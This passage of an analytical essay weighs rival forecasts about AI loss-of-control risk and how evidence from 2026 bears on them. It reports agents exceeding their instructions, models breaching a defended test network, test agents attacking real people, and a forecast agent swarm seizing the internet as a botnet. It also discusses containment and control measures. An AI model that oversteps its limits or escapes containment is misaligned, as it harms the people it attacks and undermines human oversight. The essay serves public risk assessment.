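The two readings disagree more about how well the fixes will work than about the facts. Restricting internet access limits what an agent can reach, and monitoring lets people step in, but neither changes what the agent tries to do. If the first reading is right, incidents should become rarer as laboratories adopt these controls, even as models improve. If the second is right, incidents should keep happening in new forms, because each generation of models will find gaps that the last one missed. As of December 2026 it is too soon to tell, because most of the new controls are only a few months old.

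The first reading better explains the cases so far. Every known incident needed a human mistake or a deliberate relaxation of the rules, and people could stop the agents once they noticed. No incident met the conditions officials set out in 2023 for an existential threat, which included gaining control of critical systems and avoiding shutdown.

But the first reading depends on containment, and the hacking results make containment look less dependable. The Zero Energy models broke into a network that specialists had designed to keep them out. A laboratory that tests such models relies on the same kind of barrier, though it can add human guards, which the simulated company lacked. The evidence for both of the officials' requirements therefore got stronger in 2026, as agents exceeded their instructions in real-world incidents and models overcame strong but unmonitored defences in the test.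 No one has yet seen a system do both against people trying to stop it.

The sceptics' claim that loss of control is science fiction has therefore held up poorly, at least as a flat statement. A more modest version, that people can correct today's systems, still stands. Amodei's ordering of the risks also held up poorly. In 2023 he placed misuse of biology in the near term and trouble controlling autonomous systems in the more distant future. Three years later, trouble controlling autonomous systems had occurred on a small scale, while nobody had shown misuse of biology.

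### Three quiet years

Humanity's survival since 2023 is weak evidence against the warnings. Suppose that one person that year put the chance of extinction over the next hundred years at 5 per cent, spread evenly, and another put it at zero. The first would have put the chance of surviving the next three years at 99.85 per cent, and the second at 100 per cent. Someone who in 2023 thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the sceptic a 50.04 per cent chance of being right.

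Even that tiny shift is too large if the worried person expects most of the danger later. The lack of a catastrophe so far would matter much more if that person had given even odds of extinction by the end of 2026. An undecided observer should then give the sceptic a 67 per cent chance of being the better guide, but no forecast in the table put the risk that high that soon.

The same reasoning limits what the worried side can claim from the incidents. Suppose that incidents like those of 2026 are twice as likely in a world where AI will eventually escape human control as in one where it won't. Someone who had put the chance of that escape at 5 per cent should then raise it to about 9.5 per cent. If the incidents are almost equally likely in both worlds, because software that can hack will sometimes hack the wrong target, her estimate should barely change. Nobody knows the true ratio, and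 people who read the incidents differently are in effect disagreeing about it.

### Skill and luck

A forecast can come true because the forecaster understood the subject or was lucky. Officials published their odds in the British paper, so we can estimate how much luck was involved. They gave about a 70 per cent chance that AI progress would not slow, an 85 per cent chance that open models would stay behind, and a 70 per cent chance that hacking would not become fully automated. If these odds were exactly right and the three outcomes were independent, all three forecasts would come true only about 42 per cent of the time.

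So officials who judged the uncertainty correctly should have expected to get at least one of these forecasts wrong. The outcomes were not fully independent, because faster progress makes automated hacking more likely, so being right about progress made the officials less likely to be right about hacking. They got every forecast right partly because of timing. If a company had trained a model like Mythos Preview a year and a half earlier, the hacking forecast would have failed, even though the reasoning behind it would have been the same.

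Three forecasts are also too few to separate a good forecaster from an average one. Someone who tossed a coin for each would get all three right one time in eight. Forecasts from sceptics who gave no odds or dates are even weaker evidence, because a claim that something will not happen looks correct until it happens. The pause letter's questions, by contrast, can never turn out to be wrong.

With so few outcomes to judge by, it helps to check whether the forecasters' reasons also held up. In October 2023, the British officials who wrote about biological weapons expected AI to make dangerous knowledge easier to gather, but they expected other barriers to remain, including the need for practical skill that people learn only in a laboratory. Two years later, beginners with AI wrote better plans but mostly failed to carry them out. Amodei had extrapolated from what the models knew. The models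 did learn a great deal more, as he had predicted, but knowledge was only part of what beginners lacked.

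## What each side predicts next

Few of the people who argued about AI in 2023 gave odds or dates for their claims, which is one reason events since then have settled so little. Some have now made forecasts that others can check. For the rest, we can work out what we should see by about 2030 if they are right. A forecast is a useful test only if the rival positions imply different outcomes, and several of the best-known forecasts don't meet that condition.

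### Fear and familiarity

Both sides can expect attention to fall again whenever a year or two passes without a new incident. Proponents of the tech panic cycle predict this if the alarm is a panic. But in Downs's issue-attention cycle, attention to real problems fades too, and someone who thinks the danger is grave can also expect politicians to lose interest. Fewer newspaper stories in 2029 would therefore not be evidence for either side.

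AI researchers' estimates of the danger are a better test of whether the turn was a panic. A panic should subside first among people who know the technology well, so their estimates should fall as they get used to more capable systems. In AI Impacts' surveys, however, the median estimate of the chance of extinction has so far risen, from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. If it is still 10 per cent after two quiet years, the panic explanation will be hard to defend. A fall would be harder to interpret unless the survey asked researchers why they had changed their minds, because they might have lowered their estimates after finding better ways to control AI.

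### Models that disappoint

Marcus has made a dated prediction in support of the hype position. In a draft from summer 2025, he listed things that language models did badly, such as telling the time, following the rules of chess, sticking to facts and coping with unfamiliar situations. He thought it "beggars belief" that engineers would solve all of these problems in 24 to 36 months, or by the summer of 2027 or 2028.

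Marcus's forecast is easy to get right because it includes the word "all." If a model in 2028 can run a laboratory for a month but still misreads clocks, he will be right, but that should give officials little comfort. In the same draft, he made the bolder claim that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models truly acted without human help. AISI's Zero Energy test already counts against that claim, though it took place in a simulation. METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete are the best regular check, although they cover only software. If models could reliably finish jobs that take skilled people several weeks, nobody could say their abilities had disappointed.

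El Louadi argued in November 2025 that progress was already getting more expensive. By his figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains must shrink as models approach that limit, however fast the models are improving.

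El Louadi makes a better prediction about self-improvement. He argues that if AI were improving itself, each advance should take less human effort and money than the last. He adds that no model had yet come up with a new basic design that people had not supplied. The companies hold most of the evidence. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has started to publish one relevant measure, the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a sudden, sustained improvement without a matching rise in spending would count against El Louadi. However, outsiders cannot easily check the figures.

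Critics who call the alarm hype also expect present harms to remain the main problem. Court and regulatory records would be a better guide to harms such as wrongful arrests and biased lending than the AI Incident Database, which takes its cases from news reports and so partly reflects what journalists find interesting. These critics would have to reconsider if one AI-caused disaster did more damage than several years of such harms.

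### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published the most developed sceptical forecast in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades, because developers have to turn better models into useful products and organisations then have to change how they operate. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to raise productivity, because owners had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

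Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected 2027 to be "pretty much like the world in 2025", as they recall in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They were answering a question from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world. That group, now the non-profit AI Futures Project, wrote in its 2025 article *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, or between 2027 and 2035.

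A new model with much greater abilities would weaken Marcus's case but not Narayanan and Kapoor's, because they expect abilities to keep improving but don't think this will change society quickly. Their case would be much weaker if hospitals, courts and power companies handed important decisions to the newest systems within a year or two, or if national statistics showed a sudden jump in economic output.

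A normal-looking economy would not show that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on safety depends on other predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that could do both might talk its way past the people supervising it. Forecasting is easy to test by entering people and AI in the same tournament, as long as the organisers decide beforehand how large a lead would count as meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they have not settled this. Persuasion is harder to test because no ethics committee would let researchers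 talk volunteers into seriously harming themselves. In one study they discuss, people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which plenty of people would do without being persuaded.

They also predict that people will keep control of AI, though they are less confident than they were. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". After the Hugging Face attack, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* said that known methods would have prevented the attack but that control was not a solved problem. They are now "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up, given enough investment and the right policies. They deserve credit for changing their minds, but the new forecast is harder to test because they could blame any failure on too little investment. If an agent escaped from a well-funded laboratory that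 was using the best known controls, that would count heavily against them.

### Market share and new rules

People who allege regulatory capture should expect new rules to raise rivals' costs and the leading firms to gain customers. Market share alone is a poor test, because very few companies can afford to build the largest models even without new rules. El Louadi's estimate that four firms control 90 per cent of computing power, for example, dates from a time when no American company needed a licence to build AI.

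Comparing similar countries would be more useful. If the leading firms' share of business customers rose from 60 to 70 per cent in a country that adopted new rules, and from 60 to 68 per cent in a similar country that didn't, the rules could explain about two points of the ten-point rise. Competition authorities such as the FTC could collect these figures, although companies that follow the strictest rules everywhere would make the difference harder to detect. The charge that the rules favour the leading firms would look weak if new developers kept training models above the legal threshold and open models stayed close behind the leaders.

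In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restrictions will escalate. They think restrictions can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for a few months at most, because open models catch up. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to require licences and then limit open models. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and left it unchanged for five years, their prediction would be wrong.

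Some people who fear superintelligence want to spread power more widely. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by distributing power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That does not fit the regulatory capture argument, though a law that started from this proposal could still end up helping incumbents.

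### The swarm and the next incidents

If governments acted too late, incidents should become more serious while rules stay weak, and testers should find dangers in models before companies release them. Amodei wrote in 2026 that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". He gave no dates, so nobody can score these predictions as right or wrong.

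His September essay is more specific. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls, and he thought this one might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Axios covered the essay on 12 September 2026 in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), so the forecast period would end between March and September 2027.

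If the internet is still working that September, Amodei will not have been refuted, because he was describing what a swarm could do if its goals were as badly wrong as those of OpenAI's agents. He also blamed rapid progress without the necessary guardrails, and companies have since added some. His 2023 forecast about biology was similarly conditional. The fair test would be to release a swarm without safeguards into a large, sealed copy of many real networks and see whether it can spread and survive attempts to remove it. AISI is the natural body to try this, and if the swarm clearly failed, that would count against him. But AISI's agents have already attacked real people during one of its tests, so the swarm could escape and spread through real networks.

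Early signs are mixed. Zvi wrote in *AI #192* that security researchers had carried out most of the important hacks that autumn, so there had been no major damage, though he thought this luck would run out. Some weeks later, in *AI #195*, he described another rise in incidents, most of which the organisations involved said were not attacks. Some blamed AI for overloading their systems, and others said that rushed security fixes had caused crashes. Anyone counting incidents would have to decide whether to include these.

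Incident counts are also misleading because laws such as California's SB 53 require companies to report serious incidents, so more will be reported where such rules exist, even if fewer happen. The severity of the worst incidents is a better measure. Because companies sell the same models in many countries, it makes more sense to compare companies that admit outside evaluators with companies that don't than to compare countries.

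*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October 2026 Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, blames the recent incidents mainly on poor oversight and engineering. This explanation would be wrong if the worst incidents kept getting more serious at companies that had adopted the usual security practices.

The table gives one test for each prediction.

| Prediction | Who would publish the evidence | Result that would count against it |
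|---|---|---|
| Panic: researchers' fears subside as AI becomes familiar | AI Impacts | The median stays at 10 per cent or rises after two quiet years |
| Hype: AI keeps failing at long, unsupervised work | METR | Models reliably finish jobs that take people weeks |
| Hype: present harms remain the main problem | Courts and regulators | One AI-caused disaster outweighs several years of them |
| Normal technology: AI will not beat trained forecasters | Tournament organisers | AI wins clearly, by a margin agreed beforehand |
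| Normal technology: people keep control | AISI and the companies | Agents defeat the best known controls |
| Capture: rules help the leading firms | Competition authorities | Newcomers keep entering after the rules start |
| Late response: incidents worsen while rules are weak | AISI and state officials | Models improve, rules stay weak and the worst incidents get milder |
| Late response: testers find dangers before release | AISI and the American testing centre | Attackers keep finding serious dangers that testers missed |
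| Amodei: a swarm could take over the internet by September 2027 | AISI | An unrestrained swarm fails in a realistic sealed test |

AISI's record should include only models it had a chance to examine. A company that refuses access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1, can hardly blame AISI for missing a problem in that model.

### Predictions that both sides share

More AI-assisted hacking would not show which side is right, because Amodei expects it and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They differ on what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders have usually benefited from tools that find software flaws, because they can search their own systems first. It would be evidence against their view if losses kept growing for years after hospitals and banks had the same tools as the attackers.

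If AI still makes silly mistakes in 2029, that won't settle the dispute either, because both sides appear to expect it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with the AI 2027 group, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025). According to an AI-generated abstract of the statement (Kapoor 2025), both groups expect AI to keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, while having an economic effect comparable to the internet's. The abstract may be firmer than the statement itself.

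The absence of artificial general intelligence in 2030 would not show which side was right either. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines could do every task better than people by 2042, not sooner, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 10 per cent. Marcus, who dismisses forecasts of two or three years, says that even 10 to 20 years would not be long to prepare. Its absence would count against people who gave high odds of it by 2030, but it would not show that the others were wrong to prepare.

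We can learn little about AI's consequences from better models alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, predicted in a 2021 essay what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he mostly got the direction of its effects on society wrong, which he has conceded.

### What evidence cannot settle

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will ever lead the two camps to agree. They call their view a worldview, in which assumptions, vocabulary and interpretations of evidence support one another, and they think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". But they also say research might show that the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal with disastrous results, is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting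 the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question.

Researchers may be able to find out whether a particular training method produces systems that deceive their makers. But people will go on disagreeing about systems that nobody has built, because researchers can't measure them the way astronomers could keep measuring the asteroid.

Waiting for agreement is also a decision, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* makes the general point that waiting for definitive evidence may carry its own risks. If AI is a normal technology, publishing models openly spreads power and helps defenders, but if superintelligence is coming, publishing them may put an uncontrollable system in everyone's hands. Officials have to choose a policy on open models before they know which is true.

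Some of the disagreement is political. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify its restrictions to the people they burden. Someone who thinks a government's main duty is to keep its citizens alive may accept restrictions on much weaker evidence. The two sides could therefore agree on every forecast in the table and still disagree about licences.

Evidence, including tests of AI models, cannot show how much to spend to prevent a very unlikely total loss. Suppose two people agree that a measure would remove a yearly extinction risk of one in 100,000. One counts only Britain's present population, which the break-even calculation valued at £136 trillion, and would pay up to £1.36 billion a year. The other also counts the next 99 generations, assuming each is as large as this one, and would pay up to £136 billion a year. A third person refuses to base a budget on such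 tiny probabilities.
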